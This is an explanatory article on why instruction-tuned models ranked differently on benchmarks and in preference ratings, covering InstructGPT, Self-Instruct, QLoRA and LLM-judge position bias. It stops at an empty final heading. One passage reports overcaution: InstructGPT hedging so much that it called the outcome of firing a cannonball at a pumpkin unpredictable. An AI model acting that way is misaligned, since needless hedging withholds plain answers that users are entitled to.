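# Why benchmark scores and preference ratings diverged for instruction-tuned language models

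## Two kinds of training data and two ways of scoring a model

Instruction tuning is a second round of training that turns a general text predictor into a program that does what its user asks. In 2022 and 2023, research groups applied it to the same handful of language models, with each group choosing its own training examples. They could compare the resulting models by testing them on questions with known answers, or by showing a judge two answers to the same request and asking which was better. A high rank by one method turned out to be a poor guide to a model's rank by the other. The training data and what each score measured help explain why.

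### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means it has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It holds a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to answer questions. If the input is "What causes the tides?", likely continuations include an explanation and four more questions from the same school worksheet. Many of the experiments used base models from Meta's LLaMA family, released in 2023 in sizes from about 7 to 65 billion parameters.

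The name "instruction tuning" comes from a Google team, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. The method is ordinary supervised training on pairs of a request and a desired response. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go*, a comparison of twelve instruction datasets that produced the Tulu models, write out the version that most groups used. They join request and response into one sequence of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and train the model to reduce the loss

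L = −Σ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), with the sum taken only over tokens tⱼ in the response.

Here p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Training penalizes the model only for failing to predict the response, but the request still matters because the model's predictions depend on everything earlier in the sequence. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues describe this as general practice in *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on tuning large models with less memory. They mostly follow it, but for two conversational datasets they trained on both the requests and the responses.

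So the model learns to produce text like the responses in its training set. If those are one word long, it learns to answer in one word.

### Templated NLP data and chat data

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had spent years building labelled datasets for narrow tasks such as sentiment classification, translation, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Wei and colleagues reused 62 of these public datasets. They wrote ten instruction templates by hand for each dataset and inserted the existing examples into them. For classification tasks, they also appended the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers, so that the model would answer in the expected wording.

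In an invented example in this style, the premise might be "The bakery on Mill Street shut at noon on Saturday" and the hypothesis "Customers were buying bread there at three that afternoon". The model has to say whether the premise implies the hypothesis, choosing from "yes", "no" and "impossible to tell". The entire desired response is "no".

This is templated NLP data. Some of it calls for longer answers. In FLAN, the collection just described, up to three of the ten templates per dataset reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. The other best-known collections are FLAN v2, a much larger successor with 1,836 tasks and over 15 million examples by Dettmers and colleagues' count; Super-NaturalInstructions, or SuperNI; and P3, the training data for a model called T0.

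Chat data starts with what people type to an assistant. For example, someone might ask, "My sourdough keeps coming out flat, what am I doing wrong?" The desired response is several paragraphs long. It might begin with the most likely cause, a sluggish starter, and explain how to test for that by dropping a spoonful into a glass of water. It might then discuss proofing time and oven temperature, and end by offering to look at the recipe. There is no answer key for this request, and many different responses would be good.

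Either people or a model can write such data. Volunteers wrote Open Assistant 1 (OASST1), a corpus of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, often with several ranked replies to the same message. Dettmers and colleagues kept only the top reply to each message, which left 9,846 examples. ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, so a model wrote the responses. LMSYS, the academic group that built the chatbot Vicuna, reports in its announcement post, *Vicuna* (2023), that the chatbot is LLaMA tuned on about 70,000 of those conversations.

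Wang and colleagues measured how long the two sides of an example are in each dataset. In tokens, the averages for four of them are:

| Dataset | Kind | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN v2 | templated NLP | 356 | 31 |
| SuperNI | templated NLP | 291 | 39 |
| Open Assistant 1 | chat | 35 | 213 |
| ShareGPT | chat | 71 | 358 |

FLAN v2 and ShareGPT have opposite proportions of prompt to response. A typical FLAN v2 example has a long passage as its prompt and a phrase as its response, so only 31 of its nearly 390 tokens count towards the loss. A typical ShareGPT response is more than eleven times as long as a typical FLAN v2 response.

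Self-Instruct doesn't fit neatly on either side. The language model GPT-3 generated its requests and answers from a few samples, without using old NLP datasets, yet its responses average 29 tokens, even shorter than FLAN v2's. The source of the data therefore doesn't always predict the length of the answers. In the table's four datasets, however, the two go together, which makes it hard to credit a result to one or the other.

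### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an automatic marking rule. A model's benchmark score is the share of questions it gets right, or its average credit if the rule allows partial credit. A "five-shot" score means that the prompt contained five solved examples before the real question, and "zero-shot" means that it contained none. "Chain of thought" means that the solved examples spell out their reasoning, which encourages the model to do the same before answering.

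Six benchmarks come up repeatedly.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Many of the questions come from practice exams. The scoring program compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token and takes the most probable letter as the answer. The model doesn't have to write a sentence, and random guessing scores 25% on average.

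**GSM8K** is a set of 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, each needing two to eight steps, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Only the final number counts, and Wang and colleagues take it to be the last number in the response.

BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks taken from a larger community collection, with 6,511 questions by the count in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists several criteria for selecting the tasks, including that no model at the time had beaten the average human rater on them. The tasks include working out dates and evaluating true-or-false expressions, and they are scored by multiple choice or exact match with the reference answer. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) notes that eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible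 answers, so random guessing would get about half of those questions right.

*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) is a set of questions in 11 languages, written by people who wanted to know the answers and didn't, with each question paired with a Wikipedia article. In the version that Wang and colleagues ran, the model receives the passage that contains the answer and has to give a short answer from it. The score is token F1, which allows partial credit and equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer and R is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's.

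**Natural Questions** consists of real Google search queries with short answers from Wikipedia. Language models usually answer them "closed-book", with no passage to consult, and an answer counts as correct if it matches an accepted one.

**HumanEval** has 164 problems, each giving the opening of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the result against unit tests. Pass@1 is the estimated chance that a single attempt passes, and pass@10 is the estimated chance that at least one of ten does. Wang and colleagues call this test Codex-Eval to distinguish it from their human evaluation.

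On five of the six benchmarks, the scored answer is a letter, a number or a few words, and on HumanEval it is code that a machine can run. Nobody reads the answers for tone or helpfulness. The scores are therefore easy to compute and repeatable, but they can be wrong when a program fails to find the answer correctly in the text.

### Preference ratings

A preference rating is based on judgments of whole answers. In the usual set-up, a judge sees a request and two responses in shuffled order, and says which response is better or declares a tie. The models' names are hidden, so the comparison is blind.

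Evaluations differ a good deal in who does the judging. Dettmers and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and had three of them judge each pair. Wang and colleagues recruited 18 people they call expert annotators, all researchers at the Allen Institute for AI or students at the University of Washington. These raters could look things up. They first decided whether each response was acceptable, then which of the two was more helpful and whether the difference was clear or slight. Chatbot Arena, a public website, lets visitors ask whatever they like and vote on two answers, and it reveals the models' names only after the vote.

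The most common summary of such judgments is the win rate, the percentage of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed comparison model. A win rate of 50% means parity with the comparison model, so a chatbot's win rate depends on how strong that model is. The win rate also ignores margins, so a model whose answers are only slightly better on every prompt still scores 100%.

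Some published figures can be mistaken for win rates. In the original Vicuna evaluation, the judge scored each answer out of ten, and the headline figure was one model's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT's. If a model scored 8 on every prompt and ChatGPT scored 9, the model would get 89% by this measure, but its win rate would be zero. A third format, the Elo rating, comes from chess and combines the results of many pairings into one scale, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

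Human judgments are slow and expensive, so in 2023 many groups used a language model as the judge instead, usually OpenAI's GPT-4. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model can compare two answers or give a single answer a numerical grade. In either case, the prompt may include a reference solution. AlpacaEval, an open-source evaluation tool, lists a thousand crowdworker judgments at about $300 and about ten hours, and a thousand from its GPT-4 judge at about $14 and under half an hour.

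Most of the model-judged results came from two sets of prompts. The smaller set, the Vicuna benchmark, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as role play, coding and rough numerical estimation. GPT-4 both wrote the questions and scored the answers. LMSYS itself called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but other groups tended to omit that description when they used the benchmark.

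AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. Its judge compares each of a model's answers with one from text-davinci-003 (Davinci-003 for short), an OpenAI model from late 2022, to produce a win rate. The prompts come from five earlier test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from a Berkeley chatbot called Koala, 129 from Anthropic's tests of helpfulness, and all 80 of the Vicuna questions. Because of this overlap, good results on AlpacaEval and the Vicuna questions are not quite independent. The human evaluation by Wang and colleagues used the 332 prompts from Self-Instruct and Vicuna, so readers can at least compare human and GPT-4 judgments on overlapping material.

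### The puzzle

Zheng and colleagues begin their paper by saying that users strongly prefer chat-tuned models to their base models, while tests like MMLU barely distinguish the two. Their example starts with a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. Plain LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B both answer correctly that the money supply increases, so a test with only this question would score them equally. A follow-up question then asks how this affects the user's daily life, with three examples. LLaMA repeats phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna writes three tidy paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and jobs.

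A model tuned on templated data could score higher on a benchmark than a chat-tuned model and still lose badly when somebody compared their answers. The benchmarks may have missed something that users value, or the judges may have been responding to style (an answer's length, layout, tone and fluency, as distinct from its correctness). Both could be true of the same experiment.

The meaning of a win rate depends on who judged the answers. In the Federal Reserve example, the printed verdict for Vicuna is GPT-4's. Most readers would probably agree with it, but that is a guess about people based on a model's output. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) lists comparison by humans and comparison by a language model as separate methods, though they are otherwise similar. A win rate from crowdworkers is evidence of what people like, but one from GPT-4 is evidence of what GPT-4 picks, and is evidence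 about people only as far as someone has compared its choices with theirs on similar answers.

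## InstructGPT and Self-Instruct, 2022: people rate models trained on templated tasks

In 2022, before GPT-4 became the usual judge, two research groups had people rate models trained on templated NLP data. Both groups started from OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and both groups' raters preferred models trained in other ways. Only the Self-Instruct study also tested its templated models on a benchmark, so only that study can show a change in rank between benchmark scores and human ratings.

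### How OpenAI built InstructGPT and its rivals

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors, called labelers, first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these responses. This step alone produces basic instruction-following, and the team kept the resulting "supervised model" as a baseline. Labelers then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a smaller network that predicts which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the model until its answers earned high predicted ratings.

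InstructGPT therefore differs from a FLAN model in its training method as well as its data.

For the comparison, the team also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and, separately, on T0++, the largest version of T0's data. T0++ had 96 million examples, so they sampled it down to roughly the size of FLAN, which had 1.2 million. They saved copies of each model during training and chose the one whose answers to validation prompts the reward model scored highest. For both datasets, this was the copy that had seen 896,000 examples. FLAN's score had levelled off after about 400,000, so more training of the same kind would probably not have helped. If anything, this procedure favoured the templated models, because the team picked the copies that its own labelers would most likely prefer.

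The test prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier InstructGPT models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. No customer contributed prompts to both the training set and the test set.

OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through Upwork and Scale AI to judge the models' answers. It screened them partly on how often they agreed with its researchers about rankings and about which texts were sensitive. Most of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In writing, OpenAI instructed them to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, and told them that a helpful answer isn't "overly long or rambling".

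The researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedges so much partly because they asked labelers to reward epistemic humility. For example, when they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

### What the labelers preferred

InstructGPT beat every rival of its own size. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

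| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0++ | 79 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 with a written prefix | 71 ± 4% |

The prefix in the last row is text placed before the user's request to make GPT-3 more likely to follow instructions. Two authors each spent an hour writing candidates, and the reward model was used to choose the best one. Labelers also scored each answer from 1 to 7. The FLAN and T0 models scored higher than plain GPT-3, about the same as GPT-3 with the prefix, and lower than the supervised model. So fine-tuning on nearly 900,000 templated examples raised the labelers' scores about as much as adding a well-chosen prefix.

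Ouyang and colleagues also report win rates against the supervised model, which are easy to confuse with the ones above. InstructGPT won 73.4% of these comparisons, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%, each ±2 points. The FLAN and T0 figures are better evidence about the training data, because those two models and the supervised model were all trained without reinforcement learning. The supervised model, trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, won roughly 70% of comparisons with models trained on nearly 900,000 templated examples. The paper's introduction calls the templated models "slightly worse" than the supervised one, which seems to understate the gap.

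The two sets of win rates are not fully consistent with each other. On an Elo scale, a model that beats the supervised model 73.4% of the time should beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time, but InstructGPT beat it 78% of the time. A win rate against one opponent therefore only roughly predicts the win rate against another.

The supervised model's training data was mostly short, so training on several-paragraph answers like those in later chat datasets doesn't explain why labelers preferred it. The demonstrations averaged about 43 tokens, compared with 31 for the responses in FLAN v2 and 358 in ShareGPT. The counts use different tokenizers, but that can't account for the wide gap with ShareGPT.

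Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, researchers build public NLP datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it's hard for a public dataset to cover the range of inputs that real users type.

Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them because FLAN and T0 differ from the customers' prompts in both respects. The task mix does affect the size of the result. If the FLAN model had tied with InstructGPT on classification and question answering, InstructGPT would have needed to win about 84% of the remaining prompts to reach 78% overall, and a test with more classification would have produced a closer score. The published win rate pools all the uses, so it doesn't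 show whether the FLAN model matched InstructGPT on the tasks it had trained for.

### Familiar prompts and familiar judges

The evaluation favored InstructGPT because it closely resembled the model's training. The training and test prompts both came from Playground users. The labelers who judged the model belonged to the team that had written its demonstrations and ranked its training outputs. Reinforcement learning had then optimized it against a model trained to predict that team's preferences.

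OpenAI checked for both kinds of favouritism. It hired new labelers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. It also tried prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3, and the results changed little. These are useful checks on the comparison with GPT-3, but their published results leave out the FLAN and T0 models, so the 78% and 79% come from the original labelers and from prompts written for InstructGPT.

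This weakens any general claim that demonstrations are better training data than templated tasks, because the margin might have been smaller with other customers or other judges. It does much less to weaken the narrower finding that templated data prepared GPT-3 poorly for what these customers wanted. The rough tie between the templated models and GPT-3 with a prefix is especially hard to attribute to home advantage, because none of those three models had trained on the customers' prompts or the labelers' answers, and the same reward model had helped to select all of them.

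### Benchmark losses and a partial remedy

Preference training also lowered some of GPT-3's benchmark scores, an effect Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and they trained the model they call InstructGPT this way. Each cell below gives the zero-shot score and then the few-shot score for the largest models.

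| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After preference training | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions on a passage (F1) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation (%) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
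| RTE, whether a passage implies a statement (%) | 56.3 / 61.4 | 70.4 / 71.1 | 66.8 / 76.5 |

RTE improved, so the losses were not universal. Some of the fall on SQuAD may come from wordier answers, which F1 penalizes. But the few-shot prompts included examples of short answers, and the score still dropped by almost 18 points.

The remedy works by adding a term to what the reinforcement learning maximizes:

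r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + γ log π(z), averaged over prompts and passages.

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes the current model, π, for drifting from the supervised model it started from, π₀. The third term rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text, z, well. The middle column of results uses a γ of zero, and the last uses 27.8. The team also tried strengthening the second term instead, but on a small model, raising β to 100 times its usual value didn't recover the lost scores.

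When the team added the pretraining text, the zero-shot SQuAD score rose by 16 points, while labelers' preferences barely changed. So most of the loss on that benchmark was not necessary to produce answers that people liked.

The InstructGPT paper gives no benchmark scores for its FLAN and T0 versions of GPT-3. The original FLAN and T0 models didn't lead on every benchmark, so we can't assume that these versions did. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced T0, reports that both T0 and FLAN scored below GPT-3 on HellaSwag and on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Changing the prompt format raised T0's median HellaSwag score from 33.65% to 57.93%. OpenAI's comparison therefore shows that the templated models did worse on preference ratings, but not whether they did better on benchmarks.

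### Self-Instruct tests the same models twice

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training data. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, and asked it for more. GPT-3 then produced inputs and answers for the new tasks, and simple filters removed duplicates and obvious failures. This yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, at a cost of about $600. When one author checked 200 examples, only 54% were valid in every part.

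Self-Instruct fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data, and other copies on 50,000 examples from SuperNI or 50,000 from T0's training data. This comparison isolates the effect of training data better than OpenAI's, because all the copies started from the same base model, were trained on similar amounts of data with the same fine-tuning service, and had no reinforcement learning.

The benchmark was 119 SuperNI tasks absent from the training data, with 100 examples each. The score was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer, allowing gaps. It then combines precision and recall as token F1 does. Extra words lower the score. If the reference is "no" and the model writes "No, because the bakery had already closed by then", recall is perfect but precision is 1/9, so the score is 20 out of 100.

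That helps explain why plain GPT-3 scored only 6.8. Wang, Kordi and colleagues found that it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. T5-LM, an untuned model a sixteenth of its size, scored 25.7, so GPT-3's low score can't simply reflect a lack of knowledge. Wei and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty when they gave FLAN's instructions to a base model, which scored near zero on most generation tasks. Much of the 33-point gain from Self-Instruct probably came from the model learning to answer and then stop.

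For the second test, some of the authors wrote 252 instructions they thought people would want to use, on subjects such as email, entertainment and programming. Raters graded each answer A (valid and satisfying), B (acceptable with minor flaws), C (relevant but with significant errors) or D (irrelevant or invalid).

An overlap score would have been a poor measure of performance on these instructions. One asks for alliteration, using synonyms for the words in "David wears a hat everyday", and the reference answer is "David dons a derby daily." The Self-Instruct model returned the original sentence almost unchanged. It got a D, though ROUGE-L would have given it some credit for the words "David" and "a". The model's tips for calming nerves before a class presentation got an A, though they shared little wording with the reference answer.

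These are the results of both tests, with the ratings as counts out of 252:

| Training added to GPT-3 | ROUGE-L on SuperNI | Rated A | Rated A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 0 | 1 |
| T0 data | 37.9 | 44 | 75 |
| SuperNI | 49.5 | 74 | 104 |
| Self-Instruct and SuperNI | 51.6 | 83 | 137 |
| Self-Instruct | 39.9 | 112 | 161 |
| OpenAI's own (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 | 128 | 173 |

The last model belongs to the InstructGPT family, but Wang, Kordi and colleagues describe its training as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, which makes it closer to OpenAI's supervised baseline than to the model that beat FLAN 78% of the time.

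Four of the 15 pairs of models in the table change order between the benchmark and the human ratings, and each of those four includes one model trained on SuperNI and one that wasn't. GPT-3 trained on SuperNI scored almost ten points higher than Self-Instruct on the benchmark but received 38 fewer A ratings. GPT-3 trained on the T0 data did worse than Self-Instruct on both tests, and plain GPT-3 was last on both.

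Those models were tested on new tasks from the same collection they had trained on, and Wang, Kordi and colleagues attribute their lead to the similar style and formatting of the instructions. The model trained on T0 data, which is just as templated, didn't have this advantage and scored two points below Self-Instruct. The experiment therefore shows that training on SuperNI helps with SuperNI, much as training on Playground prompts helped InstructGPT with Playground prompts. It doesn't show that templated data raises benchmark scores more than other data does.

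Adding SuperNI to the Self-Instruct training data raised ROUGE-L by 11.7 points but reduced the number of A ratings from 112 to 83. Compared with training on SuperNI alone, however, training on both datasets improved both measures, so combining the data did not lower ratings in every comparison.

Length doesn't explain the ratings here either, because raters preferred the model trained on Self-Instruct's responses, which are shorter on average than SuperNI's. The variety of instructions seems to be a better explanation. As the model was trained on more of the generated instructions, its benchmark score stopped improving after a few hundred, while its human ratings kept rising until about 16,000. The quality of the answers also mattered, since training on outputs rewritten by a stronger OpenAI model raised the share of A ratings by ten points.

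### When the authors are the raters

Two of the paper's authors, who had helped write the 252 instructions, rated the models' answers. They saw the answers in random order, without the models' names, next to a reference answer. The published figures come from one rater, and the other's ratings showed the same trends. Their agreement was fair to good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 across the four grades and 0.75 on whether an answer was acceptable (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

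Self-Instruct's researchers rated the answers without seeing the models' names, but they may still have known which model was which. Someone who works with these datasets could probably recognize the clipped answers of a SuperNI-trained model. The researchers also had a method to promote and had chosen the test instructions. The seed tasks for Self-Instruct came from the same lab, and their wording was closer to the 252 test instructions (average similarity 0.34) than to SuperNI's (0.21). Only one instruction, the generic "answer the following question", appeared in both the seed tasks and the test set.

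So the test is weak evidence of how the broader public would have rated these models, and its exact margins may not be reliable. The five-point gap between Self-Instruct and OpenAI's model, for example, could be due to chance.

The lead over SuperNI training is harder to dismiss. It's about three and a half standard errors, so it's unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts the authors wrote. The authors also had no obvious motive to make SuperNI look bad, because several of them, including the first author, had created it earlier that year.

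Self-Instruct's authors did the rating themselves because tasks such as translating first-order logic into English are beyond most crowdworkers. *REFINE-AF* (2025) reused the 252 instructions, and its authors also served as the raters.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), the paper that introduced SuperNI, compared InstructGPT with Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on SuperNI. Tk-Instruct scored higher on the held-out tasks. Crowdworkers then chose between each model's answers and the reference answers, and their preferences matched the automatic scores well. *Tuna* (2023), a later paper on instruction tuning, cites the SuperNI paper for a correlation of 0.998 between ROUGE-L and human evaluation. A correlation that high almost certainly compares averages for whole models, since judgments of single answers are much noisier. Still, people and the automatic metric largely agreed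 on templated tasks, which suggests that the reversal in Self-Instruct owed more to the change of prompts than to the use of human judges.

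## QLoRA and Vicuna, 2023: small chat datasets and large gains in ratings

The reversal in Self-Instruct was based on a few versions of GPT-3 and two raters who had helped design the test. In May 2023, the QLoRA paper by Dettmers and colleagues reported a much larger comparison, which contains the clearest reversal of the period. QLoRA stores each weight of the base model in four bits and trains only a small set of added weights, which cuts the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB. That fits on a single graphics card, so a university group could train the same models on many datasets and compare the results.

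### Eight datasets on four sizes of LLaMA

The team fine-tuned LLaMA at 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters on each of eight datasets, making 32 models. The datasets included FLAN v2, Self-Instruct and OASST1. Stanford's Alpaca has about 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model wrote by a method like Self-Instruct's, and Unnatural Instructions has about 240,000 model-written examples. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of paired assistant replies, and the team kept only the reply people had preferred from each pair. Longform attaches model-written instructions to documents that people wrote, and Chip2 is a mixture that includes code, school arithmetic and lists. All the training was supervised, so reinforcement learning can't explain the differences between these models, though it might with InstructGPT.

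The paper tested each model on five-shot MMLU. GPT-4 also scored each model's answers to the Vicuna questions alongside ChatGPT's. The ratings below give each model's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT's, as in the original Vicuna evaluation. The paper reports ratings for all eight datasets only at the 13B model size.

| Data used to tune LLaMA 13B | MMLU | Rating, % of ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|
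| None | 46.9 | not rated |
| FLAN v2 | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 48.1 | 60.5 |
| Alpaca | 47.8 | 69.4 |
| OASST1 | 46.4 | 90.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.6 | 62.5 |
| Longform | 43.2 | 53.6 |
| Chip2 | 41.6 | 59.5 |
| Self-Instruct | 33.3 | 49.1 |

The model tuned on FLAN v2 scored highest on MMLU and lowest in the ratings. The model tuned on OASST1 led the ratings by 21 points, although its MMLU score was slightly below the untuned model's. Dettmers and colleagues suggest that scores depend on how closely the training data resembles the test.

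The other datasets don't follow the same pattern. Alpaca did fairly well on both measures, and Self-Instruct did badly on both. Across all eight datasets, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings (1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones) is only 0.14, so the rankings are not close to opposite. Without FLAN v2, the correlation rises to 0.71. Seven datasets are too few to rely much on that number, but FLAN v2 clearly accounts for most of the disagreement.

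The models trained on FLAN v2 and OASST1 also have ratings at every size:

| | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, untuned | 35.1 | 46.9 | 57.8 | 63.4 |
| MMLU, FLAN v2 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| MMLU, OASST1 | 36.6 | 46.4 | 57.0 | 62.2 |
| Rating, FLAN v2 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 38.0 | 48.4 |
| Rating, OASST1 | 87.0 | 90.4 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

FLAN v2's lead over OASST1 on MMLU shrinks from 7.9 points at 7B to 1.7 at 65B. OASST1's lead in ratings grows from 42 points at 7B to 51 at 65B, with a peak of 60 at 33B. At 65B, choosing chat data over templated data lowers the MMLU score only slightly and doubles the rating.

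The smallest OASST1 model got 36.6% on MMLU, not far above chance, but GPT-4 rated it at 87% of ChatGPT's score. The largest FLAN v2 model got 63.9% on MMLU but a rating of only 48%. From 7B to 65B, the FLAN v2 models gained 19 points on MMLU, while their ratings barely changed.

Even FLAN v2's 1.7-point lead over OASST1 at 65B may not be real. Training the 65B model on FLAN v2 in three number formats gave MMLU scores of 62.5, 63.3 and 63.9. The lowest is below the untuned model's score and only 0.3 points above OASST1's. The training recipe may also have held OASST1 back a little, because its models learned to predict the users' requests as well as the replies. In a separate test on four other datasets at 7B, this practice lowered MMLU by 1.1 points on average. Neither effect is large enough to explain FLAN v2's leads at 7B and 13B.

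The amount of data doesn't explain the ratings. OASST1 had fewer than 10,000 examples (9,209 by the count in Dettmers and colleagues' preprint). According to the training settings, the OASST1 models processed about 30,000 examples, or roughly three passes through the data, while the FLAN v2 models processed 160,000. The team also trained 7B models on 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 examples from each of three larger datasets. Adding examples changed the average MMLU score by less than a point, while the averages for the three datasets differed by up to ten points.

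The comparison has some limits. The team chose its training settings by MMLU score, so other settings might have improved some of the ratings. It also cut off training answers at 128 tokens for FLAN v2 and four other datasets, but allowed whole conversations of up to 512 tokens for OASST1. The 128-token cap probably had little effect on FLAN v2, whose answers average 31 tokens. Because the untuned LLaMA models have no ratings, the QLoRA results show that chat data beat other training data, but not how much any dataset raised ratings above those of the untuned models.

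The ratings depended on the training method as well as the data. The Open Assistant project had trained its own LLaMA 33B chatbot on OASST1 with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 rated it at 78.1%, compared with 97.8% for the QLoRA model of the same size. (The preprint gave 94.9% for the Open Assistant chatbot, apparently by repeating the row for Vicuna.) Changing the method on the same base model and dataset therefore made a difference of almost 20 points.

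### The effect of answer order

GPT-4's scores depended heavily on which answer it read first. The 13B FLAN v2 model got 32.4% of ChatGPT's score when ChatGPT's answers came first and 61.2% when FLAN v2's came first. The published figure of 47.0% is an average over the two orders.

Every model in the table except GPT-4 scored higher when its answers came first. The gain was 29 points for FLAN v2 at 13B, 13 for Alpaca and 6 for OASST1. The order effect is too small to undo the reversal. Even in its worse order, OASST1 beats FLAN v2 in its better order by 26 points at 13B and 37 at 65B.

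Zheng and colleagues tested the same bias in June 2023. To make the test difficult, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced very similar answers, and asked judges to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna to a question about business etiquette in Japan. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed and praised its advice on dress. When the order was reversed, GPT-4 said Vicuna's answer was more detailed, and each explanation sounds reasonable when read alone.

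The bias also depended on the kind of question. In the same study, GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of mathematics and coding questions but on only 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions. This matters because open-ended questions are the main reason for using preference ratings.

The order effect nearly disappeared when one model was much better than the other. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and untuned LLaMA 13B. This is compatible with the QLoRA results, where the weakest models had the largest order effects, because the two studies asked GPT-4 for different outputs. Zheng and colleagues asked which answer was better, and a bad answer can gain two or three points from its position and still lose. QLoRA reported scores as a percentage of ChatGPT's, so the whole shift appears in its results. Order effects are therefore a serious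 problem for the exact percentages in the QLoRA table, but a much smaller one for the claim that FLAN v2 models lost.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Researchers can also randomize the order over many comparisons. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), which used the same 80 Vicuna questions, averaged 100 random orderings for the methods that didn't correct for position.

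Later judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half, and found a gap of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. A judge whose verdicts changed at random, favouring neither answer position, would also score zero on this measure. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counted the reversals directly, and found that three small or inexpensive judges did not give matching verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs. The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference.

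### The human tournament

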